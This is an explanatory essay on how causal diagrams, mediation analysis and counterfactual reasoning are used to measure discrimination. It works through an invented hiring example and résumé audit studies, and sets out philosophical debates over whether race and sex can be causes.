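# When disputes over causal diagrams are really disputes about values

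## Causal diagrams and where a value judgement could enter

A causal diagram is a drawing of variables joined by arrows, in which an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the method to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Epidemiologists and economists use these diagrams to work out what produces a pattern in their data. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have since applied them to discrimination and harm. They might ask whether an employer turned a woman down because of her race, or whether the decision left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Both questions require comparing what happened with something that did not, and a causal diagram is a tool for making that comparison exact.

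People who answer such questions differently may disagree about the facts, or they may agree on every recorded fact and disagree about what matters morally. The two are easy to confuse because a choice about what matters can look like a technical choice about where to draw an arrow or which variable to hold constant.

### A dispute over one set of figures

Suppose that a company receives applications from two social groups, A and B. Some applicants come with a referral, meaning that an employee has recommended them. The company's records for the year look like this:

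| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a referral | 60% | 30% |
| Hiring rate with a referral | 50% | 40% |
| Hiring rate without a referral | 20% | 10% |
| Overall hiring rate | 38% | 19% |

The bottom row follows from the others. For group A it is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.38, and for group B it is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.19.

Rejected applicants from group B complain of discrimination, pointing out that applicants from group A are twice as likely to be hired. The company accepts that figure but replies that much of the gap comes from referrals, and that an employer may reasonably prefer someone a colleague has vouched for. The applicants agree that referrals explain much of the gap, but answer that referrals go to people who already know somebody at the company, so relying on them passes old exclusions on to new applicants.

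Real disputes have taken the same form. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) revisits admissions records from the University of California, Berkeley, that statisticians analysed in the 1970s. The records showed a 14% difference in admission rates in favour of men. But men and women applied to different departments, and the dispute was over how much of the difference came through the choice of department and how much came directly from the applicant's gender.

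### Arrows, equations and interventions

The simplest diagram of the hiring dispute has three variables: the applicant's group, whether they have a referral, and whether the company hires them. Arrows run from group to referral, from referral to hiring, and from group directly to hiring. Referral is a *mediator*, a variable on a path between a cause and its effect. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, draws the same diagram with job qualifications in place of referrals, where the path through qualifications represents earlier discrimination that kept candidates from acquiring them. Leaving an arrow out is as much an assumption as putting one in. Without the arrow from group to hiring, the diagram would rule out any influence of group on hiring except through referrals.

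A diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not how much. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and chance. Plečko and Bareinboim formally define the model as having four parts: background variables that lie outside it, observed variables inside it, a function that determines each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

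For the hiring case, let G be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, let R be 1 for an applicant with a referral, and let H be 1 for an applicant whom the company hires. Let U and V be random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of each other and of G, which stand for everything else about the applicant and the day. These two equations then reproduce the table:

R = 1 if V ≤ 0.30 + 0.30 × G, and otherwise 0

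H = 1 if U ≤ 0.10 + 0.10 × G + 0.30 × R, and otherwise 0

An applicant from group B without a referral has a 10% chance. Belonging to group A adds 10 percentage points, and a referral adds 30.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside while leaving the other equations unchanged. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as replacing the variable's function with a fixed value and letting the change propagate through the model. Under do(R = 1), every applicant gets a referral, including those who would not otherwise have had one, and the hiring rate in group B rises from 19% to 40%.

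Giving applicants referrals may help them less than a comparison of applicants with and without referrals suggests. Talented applicants may be more likely both to get a referral and to impress the interviewer. Talent would then be a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Part of the 30-point advantage of referred applicants would be due to talent, and handing out referrals at random would achieve less than the table suggests. The equations rule out such a confounder by assuming that U and V are independent. Experimenters deal with confounders by randomising. In Weinberger's illustration, people with a propensity to lung cancer might also be more likely to smoke. If a coin toss decided who smoked, any remaining link between smoking and cancer would have to come from the smoking.

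Adjusting for a confounder removes a false association, but adjusting for a *collider*, a common effect of two variables, creates one. Suppose half of a company's applicants have a referral, half pass a skills test, and the two are unrelated among applicants. The company hires everyone who has a referral, passes the test, or both. An analyst who looks only at employees will find that everyone without a referral passed the test, compared with only half of those with one, so referrals will seem to go to less skilled people.

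The hiring table may have the same problem. If group and talent both affect who gets a referral, then referral is a collider, and comparing referred applicants from groups A and B means comparing people of unequal talent. The referred applicants from group B, who were less likely to get a referral, may be more talented than those from group A, in which case the 10-point gap would understate the effect of group on hiring.

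An intervention concerns what will happen if somebody acts. A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened if something had been different in a case whose outcome is already known. For example, suppose the company rejected a woman from group B who had no referral, so her U must lie above 0.10. If G were set to 1 in the hiring equation, while her U stayed the same and she still had no referral, the company would hire her if her U lies between 0.10 and 0.20. The chance of that is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11%. If G were set to 1 in the referral equation as well, she might also have gained a referral, and her chance of being hired would be about 25%.

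Those two percentages depend heavily on the equations. A different pair of equations could produce the same hiring rates but a different answer for this woman, because no record shows the same person in both groups. It is also unclear what setting G to 1 means when G is race or sex. The calculation requires that G can be changed without altering the other equations. This property is called modularity, and critics deny that social categories have it.

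### Splitting the 19 points

The *direct effect* of group on hiring is the part that does not pass through the mediators in the diagram, and the *indirect effect* is the part that passes through at least one of them. The most widely used definitions are in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), originally a 2001 conference paper. Pearl starts from a 1996 American appeals court ruling that the central question in employment discrimination cases is whether a worker of another race would have met with the same decision if "everything else had been the same". Pearl treats this almost as a formula, in which the person's race is changed and every mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change.

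Write H(g, r) for the hiring outcome of an applicant whom the company treats as a member of group g and who has referral status r. Write R(g) for the referral status the applicant would have as a member of group g, and E for the average over applicants. With group B as the starting point and A as the change, the definitions are:

Natural direct effect = E[H(A, R(B))] − E[H(B, R(B))]

Natural indirect effect = E[H(B, R(A))] − E[H(B, R(B))]

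The direct effect comes from changing only how the company treats people, and the indirect effect from changing only their referrals. In a "natural" direct effect, each applicant keeps the referral status she would have had anyway, whereas in a *controlled* direct effect, everybody is given the same status.

If nothing confounds group, referral and hiring, both quantities follow from ordinary rates. The sums run over the two values of r, with and without a referral:

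Natural direct effect = Σ [P(hired | A, r) − P(hired | B, r)] × P(r | B)

Natural indirect effect = Σ P(hired | B, r) × [P(r | A) − P(r | B)]

For the direct effect, take the gap between the groups at each referral status and weight it by how common that status is in group B:

(0.50 − 0.40) × 0.30 + (0.20 − 0.10) × 0.70 = 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10

For the indirect effect, take group B's hiring rates and apply them to the change in how many people have referrals:

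0.40 × (0.60 − 0.30) + 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.70) = 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09

So the gap of 19 points splits into a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of 9. If the company treated B applicants as it treats A applicants and B's referrals stayed the same, it would hire 29% of group B. If a mentoring scheme gave group B as many referrals as group A and managers decided as before, the company would hire 28%. *PopResume* (2026) applies the same split to AI systems that screen résumés, using a template from Plečko and Bareinboim that sorts the variables into a protected attribute, confounders, mediators and an outcome.

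The two parts add up to the overall gap here because belonging to group A is worth 10 points with or without a referral. Suppose instead that the company hired 60% of referred A applicants, so that belonging to group A was worth 20 points with a referral and still 10 without. The overall gap becomes 25 points. The formulas above now give a direct effect of 13 and an indirect effect of 9, which leaves 3 points over. Those 3 points arise only when an applicant has both advantages, and an analyst can count them in either effect. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) sets out both conventions, which would split the 25 points into either 13 direct and 12 indirect or 16 direct and 9 indirect.

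Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, therefore warns against reading the two effects as the independent contributions of two paths. Each effect comes from letting a particular change travel along some paths and not others, and its size can differ between a change from B to A and a change from A to B. The original table happens to give 10 and 9 in both directions.

"Direct" is also a relative term. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a direct cause may stop being direct once somebody adds a variable that lies in between. Suppose the job calls for a trade certificate, which 75% of A applicants and 25% of B applicants hold, whether or not they have a referral, and that managers pay no attention to group. They hire 5% of applicants with neither a certificate nor a referral, 25% of those with only a certificate, 35% of those with only a referral, and 55% of those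 with both. These rates reproduce the original table. Referred applicants from group A, for example, succeed at a rate of 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.50. The 10-point difference between the groups remains, but it now runs through the certificate, and the direct effect of group is zero. Without data on certificates, no one could tell this company from one whose managers simply prefer group A.

### Three claims about values, and a view that opposes them

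Suppose the two sides agree on the three-variable diagram and accept the 10 and the 9. The applicants can still say that the company discriminated by 19 points, and the company can still say by 10 at most, so they disagree about something other than the arithmetic. Writers on the subject have proposed three different places where values enter, and some of these claims are much stronger than others.

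The mildest claim is that people's values decide which causal question they ask. The figure of 19 measures the whole influence of group on hiring, and the figure of 10 measures its influence with referrals left as they are. Deciding which of them a complaint of discrimination is about may require judging whether a path through referrals is fair. Once the question is fixed, though, the answer could be as factual as any other. Defenders of causal methods often accept this claim. Mossé and colleagues hold that causal models can represent discrimination, but that modellers still have to make normative judgements about which contrast to test. They want modellers to state those judgements openly so that others can challenge them. Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation*, similarly argues that counterfactual tests can detect discrimination, given assumptions about which categories deserve protection.

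Another claim is that when the evidence fits more than one diagram, values decide which one people adopt. Few people dispute that evidence can fit several diagrams. Suppose that test scores and starting pay are correlated across a company, but not among people with the same interview rating. Scores may affect ratings, which then affect pay. Pay may instead affect ratings, which then affect scores, or ratings may affect both. All three diagrams imply the same pattern of association, so no amount of data on those variables can distinguish them without further assumptions. Knowing the order of events helps a great deal, since pay set after the interview cannot have influenced the interview. According to a theorem reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the data determine a single diagram if the time order is known, there are no hidden common causes and some technical conditions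 hold. Hidden variables are the usual obstacle, and the case of the missing certificates shows how much can depend on one.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three procedures that infer diagrams from data on the same public dataset about income. Paths that mattered for judging fairness appeared under one procedure and were absent or unresolved under another. Expert knowledge can rule out some diagrams, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees experts will agree, and describes a diagram as the representation of a worldview. Saying that values settle the remaining choice is a further claim. A tribunal more afraid of clearing a guilty employer than of condemning an innocent one might adopt the diagram with the direct arrow, but it might also declare the matter undecided, which Zanna and colleagues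 regard as a legitimate result. They also insist on separating doubt about an unrecorded confounder, doubt about the direction of an arrow, and moral disagreement over whether a path is legitimate.

The strongest claim is that values help determine the causal facts themselves, so that even unlimited data would not provide a value-free answer. For example, an applicant's rejection might be attributed to the manager's decision, the referral scheme, or the applicant's lack of contacts. Some theorists hold that which of these caused it depends partly on what counts as normal or proper conduct. Statham (2018), in *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement*, argues that in the debate over alternative energy, people's normative commitments matter beyond such judgements about single events. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) argues that any distinction between direct and indirect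 effects of race is ambiguous until someone specifies what race and racial discrimination are. This could be read as a call for a more precise question, or as the stronger claim that until then there is no fact to discover.

The opposing view, *separability*, is that analysts can finish the causal work before anyone makes a moral judgement. Plečko and Bareinboim come close to it when they propose that engineers develop the methods for detecting bias while lawyers, policymakers and social scientists supply the norms. The analyst measures how much of a disparity each mechanism produces, and the law then determines which mechanisms count as a business necessity, the defence that a practice serves the needs of the job. But they also write that defining the fair world a system should aim at takes normative work, so they do not confine norms to the final step. In the hiring dispute, separability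 means that the analyst reports a direct effect of 10 points and an indirect effect of 9, and a tribunal then decides whether hiring on referrals is fair. If the tribunal later changes its mind, the two figures do not change.

Separability implies that two analysts with opposite moral convictions and the same evidence could sign the same causal report. They could do so even if their values determine which questions they ask, as long as the report covers every question either might want to ask. If the evidence fits several diagrams, they could still sign a report that gives the results under each one, but perhaps not a report that gives only a single result. If values help determine what causes what, there may be no report that both analysts could sign.

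## Choosing a variable to stand for race or sex

In the hiring equations, moving an applicant from group B to group A meant replacing a 0 with a 1. If G stands for race or sex, someone has to say what that change means for a real person. It could mean that the manager reads a different name on the form, that the applicant has lighter or darker skin, or that she grew up in a different family, neighbourhood and school. Each of these changes could affect her chance of getting the job differently. Some statisticians have concluded that race cannot be a cause, while others have looked for a narrower variable to replace it in the diagram.

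### Whether a cause must be something people can change

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland published an article on causal inference containing the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Holland worked in the potential outcomes framework, which defines the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between two outcomes, one with the treatment and one without:

Effect on person i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

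Researchers usually estimate the average of these effects by assigning the treatment at random. Holland counted as causes only "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments" (quoted in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*). A drug meets this condition, but race seems not to, because no experimenter can change an applicant's race and leave everything else about her the same.

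Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument in steps:

1. A person's race is a necessary property of that person.
2. So a Black applicant could not have been white.
3. So no statement beginning "had she been white" can be true, except in the empty sense in which anything follows from an impossibility.
4. So the effect of race on her is undefined.
5. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.

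It follows that race is not a cause. Holland thought it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him, a white man, if he had been Black.

Marcellesi rejects the first and fifth steps. A child's results in primary school plainly influence which secondary schools admit the child. Yet Holland also denied that results could cause the choice of secondary school, since it is hard to picture them as a treatment in an experiment. If the framework cannot treat results as a cause, it leaves out some real causes, and race could be one of them.

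Marcellesi finds no support for the claim that race is a necessary property except the supposed impossibility of an experiment, and something can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. Marcellesi also describes an experiment that might work. If race depends on some mixture of biology and environment, a researcher could randomly assign both to embryos thirty days after conception, using genetic engineering and swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it would break no law of nature. Marcellesi concedes that it would fail if race depends on ancestry, since nobody can change whose child an embryo is.

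For others, an imagined intervention that simply sets the race variable is enough to define its effect, and no experiment is needed. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour both hold that obstacles to manipulating a variable don't affect whether it is a cause. Glymour wrote the 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes" with Madelyn Glymour.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that an intervention doesn't have to be feasible. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but everyone understands what such an experiment would look like. An intervention does, however, require that one thing can vary while the others stay fixed. If changing an applicant's race meant changing everything else about her, nobody could tell whether her race caused the rejection or was merely evidence that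 she was the kind of person the company rejects.

Weinberger adds that the trouble with race is often that there are too many possible interventions. An experimenter could change how a person looks, how others see her, or whether she lives in a society with racial disparities. Even a successful experiment on embryos would answer the wrong question for most complaints. A woman whom a company rejected last week is not asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race, since in that life she might never have applied. Marcellesi and Pearl may well be right that race can be a cause, but an analyst who writes do(race = white) has not specified which of these changes the estimate is about.

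### Two résumés, two names

The proposals for making that choice are easiest to compare on a single experiment. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan report an audit study in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In an audit study, researchers send out matched applications that differ in a sign of race or sex and compare the responses. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They sent most employers four résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a white-sounding name to one résumé and a Black-sounding name to the other.

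They drew the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, looking for first names far more common in one group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would attribute to someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not identify these names as Black, even though they were distinctively Black on the certificates.

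The share of résumés that led to a call or email inviting the applicant to an interview was as follows:

| | Lower-quality résumé | Higher-quality résumé | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 8.50% | 10.79% | 9.65% |
| Black-sounding name | 6.19% | 6.70% | 6.45% |

The overall gap of 3.2 percentage points is about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience. Better credentials helped applicants with white-sounding names but made little difference to those with Black-sounding names. Of the employers, 83% called nobody, about 8.4% favoured applicants with white-sounding names, and 3.5% favoured those with Black-sounding names.

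The names were assigned at random, so they must have produced the gap, but it is less obvious that race did. Bertrand and Mullainathan speak of racial differences throughout, but they concede in a footnote that the effects are, technically, "about the racial soundingness of names".

### Perceptions, components and signals

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, move the variable from the applicant to the person who judges her. What the experimenter changes is the employer's belief about her race:

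name → perceived race → callback

The 3.2 points then become the average effect of leading employers to believe that an applicant is Black instead of white. Nobody's race changes, so Holland's objection no longer applies. The treatment also now has a definite time, which Greiner's short blog post *Timing Is Everything* places at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The analyst can hold fixed anything that happened before that moment. Later events may result from the perception, so holding them fixed could hide part of the effect.

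For the company with the referrals, this timing nearly settles the dispute. An applicant has her referral before the manager reads her form, so the manager's perception of her cannot have caused it. The analyst would compare applicants with the same referral status and, if nothing confounds the comparison, report 10 points. The choice of variable would have excluded the 9 points that run through referrals before anybody asked whether the referrals were fair.

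Weinberger objects that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a larger diagram. A hiring manager's perception of an applicant's race does not explain why the applicant lacks the qualifications for the job. Earlier perceptions by teachers or former employers might explain it, but then the variable no longer refers to one decision-maker at one moment. Marcellesi asks whose perception counts when hundreds of employers together produce a wage gap, and why, by the same reasoning, education and experience should not also be replaced with perceived education and perceived experience.

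The proposals also disagree about cases where someone's race is misperceived, and callback rates cannot settle the disagreement. Suppose an employer rejects a white man in the false belief that he is Black. If the variable is perceived race, he received the same treatment as any other applicant perceived as Black. Weinberger prefers a model in which perceptions track race accurately, and acknowledges that its implication that this man did not suffer racial discrimination may be controversial. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, who hold that he did suffer it, because the wrong lies in acting on what race means in the society, whatever the victim's own race.

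Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into components instead. The sticks in the bundle include skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood, religion and region of ancestry, and a researcher studies whichever component bears on the question and can be changed. Each component has its own arrow:

name → callback

skin colour → callback

neighbourhood → callback

Race here is a label for the set of components, not a separate variable. Bertrand and Mullainathan would then have measured the effect of one component, the name. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) call this a partial solution and recommend components that are closely correlated with race. Surnames often are. For example, about 90% of people called Washington are Black, and 98% of those called Yoder are white.

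Dividing race into several variables can also reveal differences that a single variable would hide. According to the slides, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial category does in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, while racial category matters more in Guatemala.

Weinberger objects that the bundle does not explain why the experimenters changed the names as they did. Among the white-sounding names, Emily had a callback rate of 7.9% and Kristen 13.1%. The difference may be luck, since each female name was on only about 200 résumés. But even if it were real, nobody would call it an effect of race, although it would be just as much an effect of the name. Replacing Emily with Lakisha is informative because names give the employer evidence of an applicant's race, whether or not they are also part of it.

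Weinberger therefore keeps race in the diagram and treats the name as a *signal*, something that reliably varies with race and from which others can infer it:

race → name → callback

The experimenter keeps the qualifications the same and changes the name to one the applicant might plausibly have had if she were white. An ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, but this one works because employers still read the name as they would outside the experiment. A name they knew to be unconnected with race would be useless. Maurice and Jerome were unsuitable because employers might not have inferred the applicant's race from them. On this account, the 3.2 points are an effect of race after all, and any other signal that conveyed the same information should produce the same effect.

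Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Originals sell for more than near-perfect forgeries only because of how people value art, so the worth of authenticity is a social construction. A dealer could test how authenticity affects price by listing an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. That test wouldn't show that authenticity is just a matter of how a painting is listed. Similarly, race could depend entirely on social practice and still be distinct from the names and faces people infer it from.

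The idea also covers studies in which nobody alters a name. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police cannot see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops in daylight, that is evidence that officers are acting on what they see. Darkness blocks the signal of race without changing anyone's race or giving an officer a false belief about it.

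Auditors can apply the same design to a language model that screens résumés by submitting one résumé twice with different names and comparing the scores. A human employer would notice that the applications matched word for word, but a model that starts afresh each time can assess the same qualifications twice without the first application affecting the second score. Weinberger's account fits such an audit easily, since it requires only a name that correlates with race and a score that responds to the name. Anyone who prefers Greiner and Rubin's variable would also have to explain what it means for a model to perceive an applicant's race, and when it does so.

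### When there are too many signals to change

The résumé experiment is easy to control because the employer never meets the applicant. Suppose a researcher instead tests for sex discrimination by sending a man and a woman to the same interview in identical dresses. Weinberger takes this example from Kohler-Hausmann, a critic of counterfactual tests. The comparison is useless because an employer would interpret a dress differently on a man than on a woman. The researcher has to change the clothes along with the sex, and recognizing this requires knowing how the society treats men and women.

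A variable that stands for sex could include clothes, and other items could be added. After the first American presidential debate of 2016, a group of academics commissioned a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked Clinton herself, and some asked why he smiled so much.

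People may read a smile differently on a man, so the actor's performance may not show that Clinton's sex did her no harm. Perhaps he should have smiled less, and stood and spoken differently too. Weinberger argues that as the list of things to adjust becomes open-ended, asking how voters would have treated Clinton as a man becomes hard to distinguish from asking how they treat male politicians in general. It is then no longer clear what it means to say that her sex caused their reaction.

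Weinberger considers the causal test sound where a researcher can change a few signals in a well-defined setting, but doubtful in settings like a debate or a job interview. Even in simple settings, the test depends on a value judgement. Qualifications can also carry information about race, so an analyst who changes only the name and holds qualifications fixed assumes that an employer who relies on qualifications is not discriminating by doing so.

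Weinberger keeps the causal test because the law depends on it. In typical hiring, an employer may legally turn someone down out of sheer dislike. If nobody could distinguish changing an applicant's race from changing everything about her, nobody could distinguish racial discrimination from dislike either, and a law against racial discrimination could not be applied. This argument shows how much would be lost by giving up the test, but not that the test can be made to work in an interview.

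### What an employer perceives

Names can convey social class as well as race, so employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study might have been reacting to class. Of the mothers who chose the study's Black-sounding names for girls, 61% had finished high school, compared with 70% of mothers of Black girls in general. If employers were reacting to class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race and sex group. The correlation was negative in all four groups, but never statistically significant. With about nine names in each group, this is only weak evidence against the class explanation.

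Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask whether class is a rival explanation at all. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about an applicant's class and criminal record. If such beliefs are part of what happens when an employer perceives someone as Black, then removing their influence removes part of the effect of perceived race. A researcher may still justify removing it on the grounds that acting on those beliefs is not the kind of discrimination under study, but that is a moral or legal claim that can't be derived from the statistics.

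The same choice arises with political party. Researchers who email legislators under Black and white aliases may state the sender's party so that legislators do not infer it from the name. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* identifies a technical flaw in this design. Every legislator can see the name, but only those who open the email learn the party. The remedy is to limit the comparison to legislators who can see both. The comparison still excludes the effect of inferred party, by design. Someone who thinks that assuming a Black constituent's politics is itself racial discrimination would want to include that effect.

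Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without, and records whether they scream. The anthropologist might describe this as the same behaviour by a witch and by an ordinary woman. But the people watching may see a witch casting a spell in one case and a woman talking to herself in the other, so the hat would change what they take the behaviour to be. The anthropologist can find out what the hat leads people to believe, so the question of which description is right is partly empirical.

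They think race works like the hat. They cite an experiment in which people judged a shove to be more violent when a Black man did the pushing than when a white man did. Even when the shove is the same, what the observer sees changes with the race of the man pushing.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who compared prosecutors' decisions about Black and white people arrested on the same charges with the same number of previous arrests. Prosecutors charged the two groups at similar rates, and the researchers concluded that perceived race had limited effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the same arrest record can mean different things for Black and white people. If police arrest Black people more readily, a clean record is more surprising for a Black man than for a white man.

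Some invented figures make the point exact. Suppose that half the men in each of two groups have committed some offence. In the heavily policed group, police have arrested 80% of the offenders and 30% of the others. In the lightly policed group, they have arrested 40% of the offenders and 10% of the others. The chance that a man with a clean record is an offender is then:

Heavily policed group: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 22%

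Lightly policed group: (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

A prosecutor who treats everyone with a clean record the same treats people with equal records equally, but not people with equal probabilities of having offended. No analyst can equalise both, so calling the prosecutor fair or unfair requires deciding which similarity entitles two people to the same treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard that decision as unavoidably normative.

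They do not conclude that tests of discrimination are impossible, nor do they dispute the moral conclusions people have drawn from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. They want researchers to state both a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and to defend them. (Hu has elsewhere argued from audit studies to a bolder claim, that causal facts themselves can depend on values.)

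Like Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Weinberger holds that norms help determine what an analyst changes and what stays fixed, so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about how much a causal test can establish once those choices are made. The résumé experiment supports Weinberger on this point. Replacing one set of names with another lowered callbacks by 3.2 percentage points, whatever employers took the names to mean, and anyone can repeat the experiment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have the stronger case when a researcher goes further and claims that the effect is due to race "itself", or that controlling for class or arrests has isolated it.

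### Reasons to withhold judgement

Most research on race uses records of real people, because researchers can rarely assign even a signal of race at random. Tolbert's *Causal Agnosticism About Race* (2024) argues that when research relies on such records, it is reasonable not to judge whether race is a cause. This is a claim about what the evidence justifies believing, so it leaves open whether race is in fact a cause.

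The main difficulty is *positivity*. When analysts hold background characteristics X fixed, they compare people who share the same values of X but differ in race. That requires people of every race at each value:

P(race = r | X = x) > 0 for every race r and every value x

Suppose a town's richest neighbourhood has 200 white households and no Black ones, while its poorest has 50 white households and 300 Black ones. An analyst can compare the health of Black and white residents at equal wealth in the poorest neighbourhood, but not in the richest. The analyst can still use a statistical model to produce an estimate for the whole town, but that estimate relies on the assumption that the pattern among the poor continues among the rich, which the analyst cannot test with these data.

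Sometimes the gap exists only because the sample is small, and more data will fill it. But if an institution such as American slavery has shut a group out of wealth or office altogether, no amount of data will help. Tolbert later used this point to argue for reparations, on the grounds that severe racial inequality prevents researchers from learning the effects of race, so reducing it would improve knowledge as well as justice.

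Tolbert raises another doubt that bears on Sen and Wasow's bundle. Researchers once studied the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, but the total combines one type that raises the risk with another that lowers it, so the effect of increasing it depends on the mix. Race may be ambiguous in the same way. The category "Black" in American income statistics includes recent Nigerian immigrants, many highly educated, and descendants of people whom slavery and later dispossession kept from building wealth. An average over both groups may not predict what would happen to either.

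One objection is that the analyst should not hold wealth and neighbourhood fixed, because they are largely results of a person's race. An analyst who adjusts only for age and sex will have plenty of people of every race to compare. Tolbert replies that, on some accounts of how societies create races, wealth and status also help make someone a member of a race, so the causal arrows run in both directions. An experiment that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite gives this some support: people were more likely to classify a face as white when the person wore high-status clothes, and as Black when the clothes were low-status. But the experiment concerns snap judgements of strangers. Tolbert's reply needs evidence that comes closer to showing that becoming rich makes a Black woman less Black in the eyes of her society.

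Tolbert's doubts have much less force against audit studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names themselves, so both kinds of name appeared on both higher- and lower-quality résumés, and positivity held by design. Somebody could therefore accept that employers in Boston and Chicago responded to racial signals without deciding whether race causes ill health. An estimate from ordinary records can also be useful without isolating race perfectly. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022), a conference abstract, defends such estimates as a starting point for investigating the mechanisms by which racism produces disparities, which policy can then address.

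### What evidence can settle about the variable

Surveys can show which names employers read as Black, and experiments can show what else employers infer from those names. Population records show whether a society contains comparable people of each race. Analysts with opposite moral views could agree on all of this and on the result of any experiment they ran.

Suppose somebody repeats the résumé experiment with a line on each résumé giving the parents' occupations, and the gap falls from 3.2 points to 2. One analyst reports an effect of race of 3.2 points, arguing that assuming a Black applicant comes from a poor family is part of how employers treat Black people. Another reports 2 points and attributes the other 1.2 to class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might add that even résumés listing the same parental occupations are not equivalent, since an employer may be more surprised to read that Lakisha's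 parents are lawyers than that Emily's are.

Further experiments could measure that surprise, but the results would not settle which figure to call the effect of race. To decide that, the analysts would have to argue about whether assumptions about class are part of race in their society, and whether an employer who turns Lakisha away for seeming poor has wronged her as a Black woman.

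## Separating a social category from its effects

A thermostat switches on a heater, which warms a room. If someone disconnects the thermostat and turns the heater on by hand, the heater still warms the room as before. The system is *modular*, meaning that setting one variable from outside doesn't change the equations for the other variables. The hiring calculations required their equations to be modular too.

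The prediction that a mentoring scheme would raise hiring in group B from 19% to 28%, for example, depends on managers continuing to treat referrals as they do now. But once referrals were common in group B, managers might give them less weight, and the equation for hiring would no longer hold. The company could find this out by running the scheme.

Colour breaks modularity, and no trial could reveal or repair the problem. Mossé and colleagues imagine a diagram with an arrow from an object's broad colour, such as red, to its exact shade, such as crimson. Nobody can turn the object blue and leave its shade crimson, because being crimson is a way of being red. Colour and shade stand in a *constitutive relation*, in which one thing partly makes up another rather than causing it. Causes come before their effects, whereas a thing and its constituents exist together. *What's Sex Got to Do With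 Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) gives the example of a university, which partly consists of its departments and students rather than causing them.

Philosophers dispute modularity even for machines. Nancy Cartwright described the flow of gas in a carburettor with four equations so interdependent that no intervention could change one without changing the others. Pearl answered that a modeller may imagine stopping a mechanism even if no tool could stop it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this answer fails for social categories, because the imagined change would produce a different object. Removing one hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, and studying the ion is a poor way to learn about water. They believe that many of the supposed effects of race and sex are part of what those categories are, as hydrogen atoms are part of water.

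### The free newspaper

In a 1984 sketch on the American television programme *Saturday Night Live*, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes about New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for nothing, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, treats the sketch as a perfect audit study but denies that such studies measure the effect of race alone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

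1. A treatment, in the counterfactual sense, changes one thing about a person and leaves the rest the same.
2. Race is a system of social meanings that slavery, segregation and immigration law built up. It is not a bodily trait like freckles.
3. Those meanings affect what a person's other traits and credentials signify.
4. So changing the signs of a person's race also changes what the rest of the application signifies.
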